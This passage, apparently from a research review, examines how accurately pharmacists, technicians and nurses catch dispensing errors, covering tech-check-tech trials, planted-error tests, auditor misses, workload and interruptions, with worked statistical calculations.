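| Fleagle Miller and colleagues, Wisconsin | 0.26% of prescriptions | 0.05% | An observer for pharmacists, a pharmacist for technicians |
| Andreski and colleagues, Wisconsin | 0.16% of prescriptions | 0.01% | Pharmacists, interns or technicians before, pharmacists after |
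| Abbasi and Franz, sterile products | 0.40% of doses | 0.43% | A pharmacist |

### What a 99.8% result requires

Peter Ambrose, who led the California trial, told Drug Topics that trained technicians "are at least as accurate as pharmacists" (*California accepts 'tech-check-tech' in hospitals*). The trial supports this for checking accuracy, but there is less evidence on detection rates. Wilson (2002), in *Review of Tech-Check-Tech*, found ten studies that compared technicians with pharmacists, and only two gave a detection rate. In those two, technicians caught 97% of errors and pharmacists caught 94%.

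How hard it is to reach the 99.8% pass mark depends on the filling-error rate, *p*. A checker may let through errors in at most 0.2% of all items, so the detection rate must be at least 1 − 0.002/*p*. In Cina's American hospital, observers found a filling-error rate of 3.6%, so a checker would have to catch 94% of errors to pass. The pharmacists there caught 79% and would have failed. If *p* is 0.2% or less, a checker can pass without catching any errors.

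The table applies this to a validation run of 500 items that allows one mistake. The last column gives the chance that a candidate who approves everything without looking would pass, assuming errors occur at random and the auditor finds them all.

| Filling-error rate | Expected wrong items in 500 | Detection rate needed for 99.8% | Chance of passing without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 18 | 94% | Practically none |
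| 1% | 5 | 80% | 4% |
| 0.4% | 2 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0% | 91% |

The test is demanding where people fill medicines by hand, because candidates have more errors to catch. The audits of hospitals and American community pharmacies found filling-error rates of around 2% to 4%, and the Washington figures imply about 1.4%. The test may not distinguish well between a careful technician and a careless one if a scanner has already stopped most wrong products. North Dakota's template is even easier to pass. With 100 items, one permitted mistake and a filling-error rate of 1%, a candidate who approves everything passes about three times in four.

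Planting errors in the validation run, as the British Columbia hospital did, would solve this problem. Wisconsin requires simulated errors in the training but not in the 500 checks that decide whether the technician qualifies.

### The auditor's own misses

A validation run or audit records only the mistakes that the auditor notices. If *p* is the error rate before the technician's check, *d* is the share of those errors that the technician catches, and *a* is the share of the remaining errors that the auditor catches, then the recorded rate of escaped errors is *a* × *p*(1 − *d*). If the auditor approves everything, *a* is zero and every technician is recorded as 100% accurate.

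Pharmacist auditors probably miss a fair number of errors. If they catch 79%, like the pharmacists in Cina's hospital, a recorded rate of 0.2% means a true rate of about 0.25%. The gap is likely to be larger, because two checkers tend to miss the same errors. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* advises that two checkers work without knowing each other's results, so that neither influences the other. In the Wisconsin trial, by contrast, the auditing pharmacist received prescriptions that a technician had already approved.

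Suppose 3.6% of items are wrong and a technician catches 80% of those errors. The technician would pass a 500-item run about one time in eight if the auditor noticed every missed error, and almost half the time if the auditor noticed only half of them.

Continuing audits also examine few items. A technician who checks 100 prescriptions on each of 250 working days will have 1,250 of them audited in a year under the 5% rule. To stay above 99.8% accuracy, the technician can have no more than two recorded errors. If the technician's true error rate is 0.4%, twice the permitted level, a perfect auditor would still record two or fewer errors in about 12% of years. An auditor who misses half of the errors would record two or fewer in about 54% of years. Iowa's rule requires a quarterly sample of 1% of each technician's checks or 25 prescriptions, whichever is greater. For the same technician, that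 is roughly 250 prescriptions a year, which is enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but not a doubling of the error rate from 0.2% to 0.4%.

### Why the Wisconsin technicians did so well

Andreski and colleagues conclude that the technicians were more accurate than the pharmacists. They may be right, but the study's design gives reason to doubt that the difference was as large as sixteenfold.

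The technicians did not check the same mix of prescriptions as the pharmacists. They could not check prescriptions that the pharmacy had mixed itself or would mail or deliver, and they had to leave any with a technology override to a pharmacist. An override can mean that the product is not the one the system expected, for example because its National Drug Code has changed, so these prescriptions probably contain more errors than most. Andreski and colleagues describe no such exclusions for the pharmacists' checks.

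The auditors also changed. During the baseline period, a second pharmacist, an intern or a trained technician rechecked at least 50 prescriptions a day for 15 days. Once technicians had taken over the checking, only pharmacists could audit them, and they rechecked at least 5% of each day's work for as long as the pharmacy took part. Auditors may well pay more attention during a short, intensive count than during a small daily duty in which almost nothing is wrong. And if technicians are better checkers than pharmacists, some of the baseline auditors were better than the later ones, which would exaggerate the pharmacists' error rate relative to the technicians'.

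The pharmacies also counted their own errors and sent the researchers only totals. The researchers had recruited them for their record in patient care. Three of the original 16 dropped out, one because of staff turnover and two because of new software. Participating pharmacies had a reason to want the arrangement to succeed, and Andreski and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported data may be biased in this way. The National Association of Chain Drug Stores and the Pharmacy Society of Wisconsin funded the study. Even if no one hid errors, an auditor who is unsure whether a small discrepancy counts as an error may be more lenient when the result could reflect badly on a colleague.

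If four such influences each halved the recorded error rate, together they would produce a sixteenfold difference even if technicians and pharmacists were equally skilled. We can't tell from the totals how strong each influence was. The trial is reasonable evidence that these technicians did not let through many more errors than pharmacists on the prescriptions they were allowed to check, but weak evidence that they let through far fewer.

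### What the programmes achieved

Together, the trials are still good evidence for technician checking. In Washington, in California and in the trial of sterile products, technicians were about as accurate as pharmacists or better. These trials have different weaknesses, so one flaw is unlikely to explain all three results. In California, the technicians' average accuracy was identical at the two hospitals.

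The technicians' preparation and working conditions probably explain part of their success. They had recently trained for this one task, had passed a test in it, and knew that some of their work would be re-examined. None of this was usually true of the pharmacists, many of whom were fitting the check in between other duties. A pharmacist with the same preparation might have done equally well. The results may not extend to other health workers, since pharmacists outperformed nurses in a 1999 test with planted errors.

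A pharmacist making the final check may also notice that a dose is too high for the patient, or that a treatment should have ended. Staff at the Vancouver hospital were concerned about losing this safeguard, and Klammer and Ensom replied that ward pharmacists reviewed every patient's medicines daily. The trials counted mismatches between product and order, so they cannot show how many unsuitable prescriptions pharmacists used to catch at the final check.

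The main purpose of the programmes was to free pharmacists for such clinical work. In Iowa, dispensing fell from 67% to 49% of pharmacists' time, and patient care rose from 16% to 35%. However, six of the seven pharmacies added clerks or technicians at some point, so the change did not come from delegation alone. In the only Wisconsin pharmacy that kept usable time records throughout, dispensing fell from 62% to 14% of pharmacists' time, and patient care rose from 26% to 59%.

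More clinical work by pharmacists could prevent more harm than a slightly better final check. Medical Xpress' *Tech-check-tech* (2007), a statement from one of the two California hospitals, cites a study in which hospitals with pharmacists on the wards had 45% fewer medication errors, and 94% fewer errors that affected patients' outcomes. Hospitals that can afford ward pharmacists may be safer for other reasons, so these figures probably overstate the benefit. Pharmacists also need time for clinical work, and Iowa's rule forbids pharmacies to cut pharmacists' on-site hours when technicians take over the check.

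In Vancouver, Klammer and Ensom estimated that technician checking would save the hospital about 21,000 Canadian dollars a year after the cost of training and audits. They also suggested that random checks might be enough because errors were so rare. But the error rates they measured, 0.1% to 1.0%, were for errors left after somebody had checked every item. With only random checks, every filling error outside the sample would go out.

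## Tests with planted errors: what share a checker catches

In *Evaluating dispensing error detection rates in a hospital pharmacy* (1999), Facchinetti, Campbell and Jones criticized earlier trials of checkers for mixing filling errors with checking errors. They planted their own errors so that the detection rate would not depend on how carefully technicians had filled the medicines.

Over four months, they planted 812 errors. Pharmacists caught 87.7% of those they checked, and nurses caught 82.1%. If each group faced about half of the errors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1 to 10 percentage points, so the pharmacists were probably better, but perhaps only slightly. The pharmacists' rate is also higher than the 79% catch rate that observers measured for real errors in Cina's hospital.

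Pharmacists caught 93.3% of the wrong strengths, and nurses caught 83.3%. Surprisingly, pharmacists did better than average on these errors, although wrong strengths are supposed to be hard to see. In the French military hospital, pharmacists missed 23% of the known wrong doses, compared with 7% in this test. The planted tablets may have been easier to tell from the right ones than the tablets that technicians confuse by accident.

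### Five errors among 50 medicines

In *The effects of mental workload on medicines safety in a community pharmacy* (2013), Family asked 104 British community pharmacists and 93 pharmacy students to check 50 labelled medicines against realistic prescriptions. They worked in a mock dispensary at the University of Bath. The medicines came in two sets of 25, and most participants had 25 minutes for each set. Five of the 50 items were wrong. The errors came from a pool of 12, which Family modelled on the types pharmacies report most often. Participants knew they were looking for errors, but not how many there were.

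The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Two thirds of pharmacists miss at least one of five dispensing errors* (2014) reports the results of a test with five planted errors. Of the 103 pharmacists, 36 (35%) found all five, 49 found four, 15 found three, and 3 found one or two. Of the students, 25% found all five.

A checker with a fairly high detection rate can still miss at least one of five errors. If every error is equally easy to catch, and catching one does not affect the chance of catching another, a checker with detection rate *d* finds all five with probability *d*⁵. A 35% chance of finding all five therefore implies a detection rate of 81%, and a one-in-three chance implies 80%. Family directly measured rates of 82.6% for pharmacists and 75.7% for students. Even a checker who catches 95% of errors would miss at least one of five such errors 23% of the time.

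The errors were far from equally easy, however. These are the pharmacists' results, with similar errors combined:

| Planted error | Times checked | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug name on the label | 85 | 47% |
| Wrong quantity on the label | 38 | 47% |
| Wrong patient name on the label | 14 | 36% |
| Wrong directions on the label | 40 | 30% |
| Wrong strength on the label | 50 | 18% |
| Wrong formulation supplied | 44 | 7% |
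| Wrong quantity supplied | 90 | 6% |
| Wrong drug supplied | 104 | 2% |
| Wrong strength supplied | 53 | 0% |

Overall, the pharmacists caught about 63% of the label errors and 97% of the product errors. The 82.6% detection rate is an average of the two, so it depends on how many errors of each kind Family planted. The difference isn't visible in the pharmacists' total scores, which are close to what a uniform detection rate of 82.6% would produce. At that rate, about 40 of the 103 pharmacists would have found all five errors, 42 four, 18 three and 4 fewer.

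Family suggests that product errors stand out because medicine packs differ in colour, size, weight and feel, whereas all labels come off the same printer. The labels' small 8-point type may also have made errors harder to spot, since people in an earlier simulation by Reilley and colleagues missed more errors with 6-point labels than with 12-point ones. Family's result also fits Flynn's audit of American pharmacies, where wrong label information and instructions were the most common errors left after inspection.

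Many of the label errors would have done no harm. One exception was a label for pethidine, an opioid painkiller. The prescription allowed one or two tablets every four hours, but the label said four times a day, which cuts the maximum daily dose by a third. Of those who checked this item, 30% of the pharmacists and 96% of the students missed the error. Students also had trouble with some products. For example, 85% of them approved a wrong drug that all 45 pharmacists who checked it caught. Family thinks students may not know which strengths and formulations of an unfamiliar medicine exist.

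The pharmacists also rejected about 6% of the correct items. On average, each pharmacist rejected two to three correct items and caught about four real errors, so roughly 40% of the items they rejected were correct.

### Memory load, interruptions and the second set

Family tested whether a higher mental workload, the demands a task makes on attention and memory, makes checkers miss more errors. In one experiment, half of the participants had to remember six two-digit numbers while they checked, and the other half only one. Pharmacists with six numbers caught 81.9% of the errors and those with one caught 83.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But many participants could not recall the numbers afterwards. They may have given up on remembering them, in which case the experiment did not test a heavier load.

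In a second experiment, Family interrupted or distracted half of the participants six times per set, by telephoning them, putting a head round the door or asking questions such as "What is eight times fourteen?" These participants had five extra minutes to make up for the lost time. The interrupted pharmacists caught 80.8% of the errors and the others 84.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 percentage points worse to 4 points better with interruptions, so interruptions could still do moderate harm. Family had chosen the group sizes to detect only large effects.

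The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that interruption significantly reduced accuracy, from 90% to 70%, and Chemist+Druggist's *GPhC should collect information on dispensing errors, says academic* wrote of a "negative impact". But those figures match only the second set of items. In the first set, the interrupted pharmacists scored higher than the uninterrupted ones, 89.7% against 80.1%. The uninterrupted pharmacists were also the only group without a countdown timer, so the timer could have caused the gap in the second set.

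Interruptions may still cause errors at other stages of dispensing. Family cites an observational study by Flynn's team in which 6.65% of prescriptions contained errors when staff were interrupted, compared with 3.23% overall. That study covered the whole process, including filling, and couldn't rule out that busy periods brought both more interruptions and more errors.

Family also asked participants to rate their workload after each set. Pharmacists' ratings were unrelated to how many errors they caught. Students who gave above-average ratings to the first set caught 66.8% of its errors, while the other students caught 77.5%, but the second set showed no such difference. Students gave their ratings after the task, so some may have called it demanding because they could tell it had gone badly.

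Detection changed more between the two sets, falling from 87.0% to 77.7% among pharmacists and rising from 72.1% to 80.1% among students. Family analysed this with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people tell wrong items from correct ones (sensitivity) and how much evidence they require before calling an item wrong (the criterion). Sensitivity is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and the criterion is −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2, where *H* is the share of wrong items rejected, *F* is the share of correct items rejected, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve.

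The pharmacists' sensitivity hardly changed (2.18 and 2.23), but their criterion rose from 0.46 to 0.61. Apparently they could still recognise errors about as well as before, but had become more reluctant to reject an item. They also finished the second set three minutes sooner and reported lower concentration. The sensitivity and criterion estimates are rough because each person saw only two or three errors per set. Not every group declined, as the pharmacists with no timer and no interruptions improved from 80% to 90%.

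### Why other simulations report 93% to 97%

Pharmacy Times' *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* gives a much higher detection rate. In studies that planted errors in simulated orders and medication carts, independent double checks caught 93% to 97% of the errors. David U's *Double-Checking* (2003) reprints an American safety bulletin that gives a rate of about 95%. By the bulletin's calculation, if 5% of prescriptions contain an error and the checker misses 5% of those, only 0.25% of prescriptions leave with an error. With the 20% miss rate that Family's headline implies, 1% would.

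The two articles probably rely on the same research. The bulletin cites Campbell and Facchinetti's *Using process control charts to monitor dispensing and checking errors* and a technical report from the laboratory of Anthony Grasha, a psychologist at the University of Cincinnati. Other simulations produced less consistent results. In two by Reilley and colleagues that Family summarises, detection rates ranged from 65% to 98%.

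Different mixtures of errors could explain much of the gap, since Family's pharmacists caught 97% of the product errors. But 95% is too high for the routine check in a busy pharmacy. Pharmacy Times itself describes pharmacists who rechecked 5,700 prescriptions awaiting collection and found errors in 4.2%. If the first check had caught 95% of the errors, 84% of those prescriptions would have been wrong beforehand, which is absurd. Even a detection rate of 80% implies that 21% were wrong, far above the 2% to 4% that the audits found. Either the first check caught a much smaller share of errors than the checks in the simulations did, or the rechecking pharmacists counted small discrepancies that other researchers would have ignored.

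### What makes a second check independent

A second check is independent if the checker reaches a judgement without knowing the first person's answer. Pharmacy Times gives the example of a pharmacist who asks a colleague to check a prescription "for 10 mg of Zyrtec", an allergy medicine. The colleague now expects to see 10 mg and may see it even if the prescription says something else. This effect is stronger if the person asking is more senior. For a calculated dose, both people should calculate it separately and then compare results.

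The same expectation makes it hard for people to find their own mistakes. Someone who has misread 5 mg as 10 mg will look at the 10 mg box and see what they expected. British guidance described by Family therefore recommends that checkers read the prescription first and then the medicine. It advises against checking one's own work, but a pharmacist who works alone should at least take a mental break, for example by preparing another prescription before checking the first.

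Pharmacy Times' *Mental Errors in the Pharmacy* gives a more optimistic estimate of self-checking, reporting that each further check found 95% of the errors the previous one had missed, although detection fell the longer pharmacists worked without a break. Yet periodic self-checking reduced errors by only 21%. The two figures are compatible if pharmacists rechecked about a fifth of their work, but the article does not report the share.

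Two people who work separately may still miss the same errors, such as a mix-up between look-alike pills. *Double-Checking* distinguishes mental lapses, which a colleague is unlikely to share, from errors that the task makes likely, such as misreading a decimal point that is hard to see. In one case, a pharmacist correctly calculated an infant's dose of interferon as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68 mL, ten times the correct dose. A second pharmacist independently calculated 0.068 mL as well, but then misread the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068.

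### Double-checking on hospital wards

In many hospitals, two nurses must check certain high-risk medicines before one of them gives the dose. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of how well nurses follow such rules. It cites observational studies in which nurses made the required second check for between half and nearly all of the doses. It also cites a 2020 review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking prevents more errors than single-checking. That review found only three good studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only whether nurses had made the checks.

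Lack of independence may be part of the reason. In one study that Zhao and colleagues include, nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Checks in which the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer had no significant benefit.

An older comparison found that adding a second checker had a small effect. According to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. A second checker who independently caught 80% of the errors the first one missed would have reduced the rate to about 0.6. Both recorded rates are so low that the researchers probably missed many errors, so the true reduction could have been larger or smaller.

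People also miss errors when they leave out parts of the check. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians prepared an opioid dose in a room with planted hazards. 55% noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form, and 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband did not match the electronic record. The typical participant carried out one of the seven steps of the double check.

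Pharmacists may skip steps because nobody taught them a procedure. Family cites interviews in which many British pharmacists said they had received no training in the final check and had developed their own method, while checking technicians had received standard training. In a small test of hospital pharmacists and students, only one participant found every error, a pharmacist who had also made the most detailed plan of which items to compare with each other. One person's success is weak evidence, but it fits the good results of the trained technicians.

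### Feedback and goals

According to Pharmacy Times, Grasha's team also gave pharmacists constructive feedback on their errors and asked them to set goals for catching more. The pharmacists' ability to detect and prevent errors improved by 103%. After two weeks, some pharmacists aimed only to maintain their performance, but still detected 22% more errors than a control group without feedback.

The 103% increase cannot be a rise in the detection rate from around 80%, because the result would exceed 100%; the starting rate would have to be below 50%. More likely, Grasha counted the errors that pharmacists caught. Family says that one of Grasha's large workplace studies relied on pharmacists' own reports of errors they had made and then corrected. If the feedback study did the same, part of the increase may have come from more diligent recording. The comparison with a control group is better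 evidence, but it has the same weakness if both groups kept their own logs. Feedback probably helps, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Planted errors would make it easier to tell checkers what they missed, because the researcher who planted an error can do so the same day, without waiting for a complaint.

### How many errors to plant

To estimate a miss rate *m* to within a margin *E* with 95% confidence, researchers need about 1.96² × *m*(1 − *m*) / *E*² errors. For a miss rate of 20% and a margin of five percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 errors. Planting them would take about five weeks at the pace of Facchinetti's study, which was roughly 200 a month. An audit in a hospital like Cina's, where 3.6% of items were wrong, would have to cover about 6,800 items to find as many.

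The formula assumes the misses are independent. If a few people check all the planted errors, one careless checker affects many results, so the researchers need to plant more errors. For example, if each person checks 25 errors and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 3.4, to about 840.

A handful of planted errors is also too few to judge an individual pharmacist. A pharmacist who catches 80% of errors in the long run will find all five in a test like Family's about a third of the time and miss two or more about a quarter of the time. To measure each pharmacist's miss rate to within five percentage points, a pharmacy would have to plant about 246 errors per person.

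An organisation that plants errors continuously can track the miss rate on a control chart, the method named in the title of Campbell and Facchinetti's paper. The chart shows the rate for each period, usually with limits three standard errors above and below the long-run average. A point outside the limits suggests a real change rather than chance. With 50 planted errors a month and an average miss rate of 20%, the limits are 3% and 37%, so the miss rate would have to nearly double to cross the upper limit. With 200 errors a month, the limits narrow to about 12% and 28%.

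### Where a planted test can mislead

Swapping medicines at random produces mistakes that are easier to spot than the ones technicians make, because technicians often confuse medicines that look alike. Family tried to avoid this by copying the kinds of errors that pharmacies had reported. But pharmacies can only report errors that somebody noticed, so the errors that are hardest to spot may be missing from those reports. Both problems would make the measured detection rate too high.

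People who know about a test may also be more alert. Pharmacy Times reports that when pharmacies posted warnings about 30 error-prone products, errors with other drugs fell by 56%, apparently because staff became more aware of errors in general. Family's pharmacists had no customers waiting and about a minute per item, while hospital pharmacists averaged 45 seconds in measurements that Family cites. However, no patient depended on the result. A British pharmacist at the time could face criminal prosecution for a serious dispensing error, a strong reason to check real medicines more carefully than test items. The pharmacists in Lester's online task, who also had no patients, caught 81% without AI advice.

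Errors are also more common in a test than in practice. In a pilot with 25 participants, Family compared sets in which 10% and 24% of the items were wrong. Participants caught 83% of the errors at the lower error rate and 72% at the higher one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pilot was small, and even its lower error rate was well above that of most pharmacies, so it cannot show how people check when one item in 1,000 is wrong.

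Planting errors during ordinary work puts patients at risk, unlike a test in a mock dispensary. In Facchinetti's study, pharmacists missed 12.3% of the planted errors and nurses missed 17.9%. If nurses had checked everything the pharmacists approved, and their misses had been independent, about 18 of the 812 planted errors would have passed both checks unless someone had removed them. Someone therefore has to track every planted error, take back any that the checker approves, and account for any that go missing, because a planted error that leaves the pharmacy is as dangerous as a real one.

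## Workload: how errors change with the number of items checked

A pharmacist who checks twice as many items in a shift would miss twice as many errors even if each check were as careful as before. Researchers therefore have to divide the errors missed by the number of items checked to find out whether a faster pace makes the checks themselves worse.

### Errors per shift and errors per order in Houston

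*Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* (Gorbach, 2013) examined errors at a large hospital in Houston, where 50 pharmacists verified 1,887,751 medication orders between July 2011 and June 2012. The hospital's voluntary reporting system recorded 92 errors in this work, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders. A journal article reported the results in 2015. According to Pharmacy Times, the error rate rose from 2.58 per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders each to 8.44 at 201 to 400 orders and 11.11 at more than 400.

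The busiest shifts had more than four times as many errors as the quietest, but the pharmacists also handled about three times as many orders on those shifts. The table uses an assumed typical load for each band because the published figures give only each band's limits.

| Orders per pharmacist per shift | Errors per 100 shifts | Assumed typical load | Errors per shift, lowest band = 1 | Errors per order, lowest band = 1 |
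|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 2.58 | 150 | 1 | 1 |
| 201–400 | 8.44 | 300 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| More than 400 | 11.11 | 450–500 | 4.3 | 1.3–1.4 |

On these assumptions, the risk per order rises by about 60% from the first band to the second and doesn't rise further in the third. Most of the fourfold increase comes from the larger number of orders. But the result is sensitive to the assumed loads. If the typical loads in the first two bands were 180 and 280 orders, the risk per order would double from the first to the second.

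This calculation also gives error rates that are too high. At 150 orders a shift, 2.58 errors per 100 shifts would mean 17 errors per 100,000 orders, more than three times the hospital's overall rate, and the other two bands come out even higher. The three bands can't all be so far above the average. Gorbach probably counted shifts of the whole pharmacy, with several pharmacists on duty. At three shifts a day, 92 errors in a year's 1,095 shifts is 8.4 per 100, which fits the published rates.

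If so, the last column of the table is right only if each band had the same number of pharmacists on duty. Where the load per pharmacist was high because colleagues were missing, the pharmacy handled fewer orders in total than the table implies, and the risk per order rose more steeply than the table shows. Where the load was high despite a full staff, the risk rose less. Gorbach found that error rates differed significantly with the number of pharmacists on duty, but the published summaries don't show whether they were higher or lower with more pharmacists.

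The study also concerned order verification, not the final check. The largest group of errors, 13%, involved duplicate orders for the pneumococcal vaccine, which a pharmacist comparing a vial with its label would not notice. The 92 errors are only those that somebody reported. Kevin Garey, one of the researchers, told Pharmacy Times that the process was "remarkably safe", but voluntary reports miss most errors, so they cannot show this. Under-reporting would not distort the comparison between bands if staff reported the same share of errors on busy and quiet shifts. If they reported a smaller share on busy shifts because they had less time, the true increase was steeper.

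Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015) adds that 31 of the 50 pharmacists made at least one reported error. If the 92 errors had been spread at random across equally busy pharmacists, about 42 would have had at least one. Some pharmacists therefore made errors at a higher rate, worked more shifts, or had colleagues who reported more errors.

### Prescriptions per hour and per day

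*Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics* (Malone, Abarca and colleagues, 2007) measured a rate per prescription instead of errors per shift, so busier pharmacies would not score worse just because they filled more prescriptions. The study combined a survey of 672 community pharmacies in 18 American metropolitan areas with insurance claims from the first three months of 2003 to calculate how often each pharmacy dispensed drugs that can interact harmfully. Each extra prescription per hour in the pharmacists' workload was associated with 3% higher odds of dispensing such a combination, which compounds to 34% higher odds for ten extra prescriptions per hour.

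This is again a failure of order verification. The comparison is also between different pharmacies, not between busy and quiet hours in the same pharmacy. Pharmacies whose software gave detailed information about interactions also dispensed more of the harmful combinations. Better information is unlikely to have caused this, so these pharmacies probably differed in other ways, such as how many drugs their patients took. Busy pharmacies may have differed in the same ways.

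Shao, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services*, followed the same two hospitals in Taiwan from 2012 to 2018. Pharmacists there do all the dispensing because Taiwan prohibits technicians from helping. They handled an average of 52 prescriptions per working day and recorded about 8 dispensing errors per 10,000 prescriptions. Over the whole period, each extra prescription per pharmacist per day was associated with 4% fewer recorded errors. The figure was 3% fewer in 2012–2015 and 0.9% more in 2016–2018.

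Shao and colleagues call the 4% decrease "deceptive". They think busy pharmacists reported fewer of their errors in the early years, when the reporting system was less convenient. The difference between the two hospitals supports this explanation. Their workloads were nearly the same, at 51 and 52 prescriptions a day, but one recorded 13 errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the other 1, which is more likely to reflect a difference in reporting than a tenfold difference in accuracy.

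The later result is more believable, but it is small and imprecise. The average workload fell only from 53 to 47 prescriptions a day over the seven years. The 2016–2018 estimate implies about 5% more errors for six more prescriptions a day, with a 95% confidence interval from practically none to 11%. Monthly averages also don't show the busiest hours, when a pharmacist is most likely to rush.

Pharmacists also questioned fewer prescriptions when they were busy. The rate of suggestions to doctors fell by 2% with each extra prescription per day, and it fell even for problems the computer had flagged. Like the error counts, these figures rely on pharmacists' own reports. But the suggestion rate still fell with workload in 2016–2018, when recorded errors no longer did, so less reporting probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Shao and colleagues suggest that busy pharmacists put accurate dispensing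 ahead of reviewing prescriptions. If so, a count of filling mistakes would miss some of the harm from a heavy workload.

The three field studies agree more closely than their headline figures appear to. In Taiwan's later period, one more prescription an hour, or eight more in an eight-hour day, would mean about 7% more errors per prescription. The increase between Houston's first two bands is 2% to 3% for each extra order an hour, close to Malone's 3%. The agreement may be accidental, because the studies measured different errors and each estimate is uncertain. Still, none of the three supports the idea that errors per item multiply when pharmacists get somewhat busier.

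### Faster checking in simulations

An experiment can change the pace of checking while keeping everything else the same. For *Workload, Error Detection, and Experienced Stress in a Simulated Pharmacy Verification Task*, Reilley, Grasha and Schafer (2002) trained 102 college-age people to look for errors in filled prescriptions in a realistic mock pharmacy. One group checked 72 orders in two hours, an average of 100 seconds each, and the other checked 120, an average of 60 seconds each.

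The faster pace reduced detection only modestly overall, but the detection rate varied widely at that pace, and participants had difficulty catching data-entry mistakes, the kind that produce a wrong label. These effects were small at the slower pace. Participants' scores on signal detection measures, which Family also used, were about the same as those of pharmacists in field studies. The difficulty with data-entry mistakes is consistent with Family's test, in which pharmacists missed far more label errors than product errors. Perhaps people who are short of time still look at the tablets but read less of the label.

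The participants with 120 orders did not report a significantly heavier workload or a worse mood than those with 72. In Family's test, too, pharmacists' ratings of their workload were unrelated to how many errors they caught. A manager who waits for checkers to complain of overload may therefore find out too late that the checkers are missing more errors.

The simulation and the field studies found effects of different sizes. The faster group in the simulation checked 24 more orders an hour than the slower one. If the odds of an error had risen by 3% with each extra order, as in Malone's pharmacies, they would have doubled, which is more than a modest increase. The difference may arise because Malone's figure does not hold so far outside the usual range, or because the participants only had to check orders. In a working pharmacy, pharmacists also deal with telephone calls, vaccinations and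 impatient customers during a busy hour, and may have been on duty for ten hours. The participants were also students who worked for two hours with no patients, so they may have responded to time pressure differently from pharmacists.

Too little work might also do harm, for example through boredom. Grasha and Schell (2001), in *Psychosocial Factors, Workload, and Human Error in a Simulated Pharmacy Dispensing Task*, had participants fill 42 orders in either 70 or 80 minutes. Participants made more mistakes in choosing the product at the faster pace, but more data-entry errors at the slower pace. This is weak evidence that a slow pace is harmful. The two paces differed by only 14 seconds an order, participants filled orders rather than checking them, and Grasha and Schell tested so many possible causes, including stress and school grades, that some were likely to look important by chance.

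The field studies show no sign of such harm either. In Houston, the lowest band had the fewest errors per order, and the night shift had a lower error rate than the day or evening shift. But even the lowest band meant at least 100 orders a shift, so the study does not cover checkers who have almost nothing to do. The vigilance decrement, a fall in detection during long, monotonous watching, is a separate matter from the number of items per hour.

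### Interruptions during a check

Busy pharmacists are also interrupted more often, so studies of workload partly measure the effect of interruptions. A 2025 review of 51 studies, summarised in Monash University's *The distraction dilemma*, found up to 20 interruptions an hour. The main sources were telephone calls and questions from customers and other staff.

Flynn (1999), in *Impact of interruptions and distractions on dispensing errors*, filmed 14 pharmacists and 10 technicians in a hospital's outpatient pharmacy for 23 days. Each person was interrupted about six times an hour. An investigator compared all 5,072 filled prescriptions with the doctors' orders and found that 80% of the errors were wrong label information. The error rate with interruptions was about twice the overall rate, but it applies to sets of prescriptions, not individual ones. A large set takes longer to fill, so it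 is more likely to be interrupted. If Flynn counted a set as wrong when any prescription in it was wrong, large sets would also have a higher error rate simply because they contain more prescriptions.

An experiment with nurses avoids this problem. Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues (2014), in *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, had 18 chemotherapy nurses work in a simulated clinic where some medicines contained planted errors. Each nurse did every task both with and without interruptions. These are the numbers who missed the error:

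| What the nurse had to check | Missed without interruption | Missed with interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine name | 3 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Dose | 4 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Volume in the syringe | 9 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Volume set on the portable pump | 10 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Patient's identity | 7 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

With interruptions, the miss rate across all five checks rose from 37% to 54%, almost entirely because of the two volume checks. Nurses had often missed volume errors even when they weren't interrupted. Prakash and colleagues suggest that nurses pay more attention to the name and dose, so interruptions may mainly worsen the checks that people already do less carefully.

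Family found a much smaller effect among pharmacists, who caught about four percentage points fewer errors when interrupted. But Family interrupted them six times per 25 items, so at most a quarter of the checks were affected. In Prakash's clinic, the actors interrupted the check that contained the error. If an interruption adds 18 points to the miss rate of the check it affects, interrupting a quarter of the checks raises the average miss rate by about 4 points. The two experiments may therefore agree, although Family's estimate is so imprecise that the match could be chance.

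Prakash's team then gave 19 nurses a quiet booth, a fixed order of checks and software that required them to confirm each item. The actors interrupted these nurses just as often, but the nurses' overall miss rate was 35%, about the same as the first group's without interruptions. The nurses had also just had 30 minutes of training, and the experiment cannot show which of the changes helped. Even with all the changes, 11 of the 19 nurses missed each wrong volume.

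### Daily limits for cervical smears

American law limits how many cervical smears one person may examine in a day. A smear is a glass slide of cells from the cervix. Laboratory workers called cytotechnologists search it for changes that could lead to cancer. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) summarises the rules for screening by eye. A supervisor sets each person's limit according to their performance and reviews it every six months, and nobody may exceed 100 slides in an eight-hour day.

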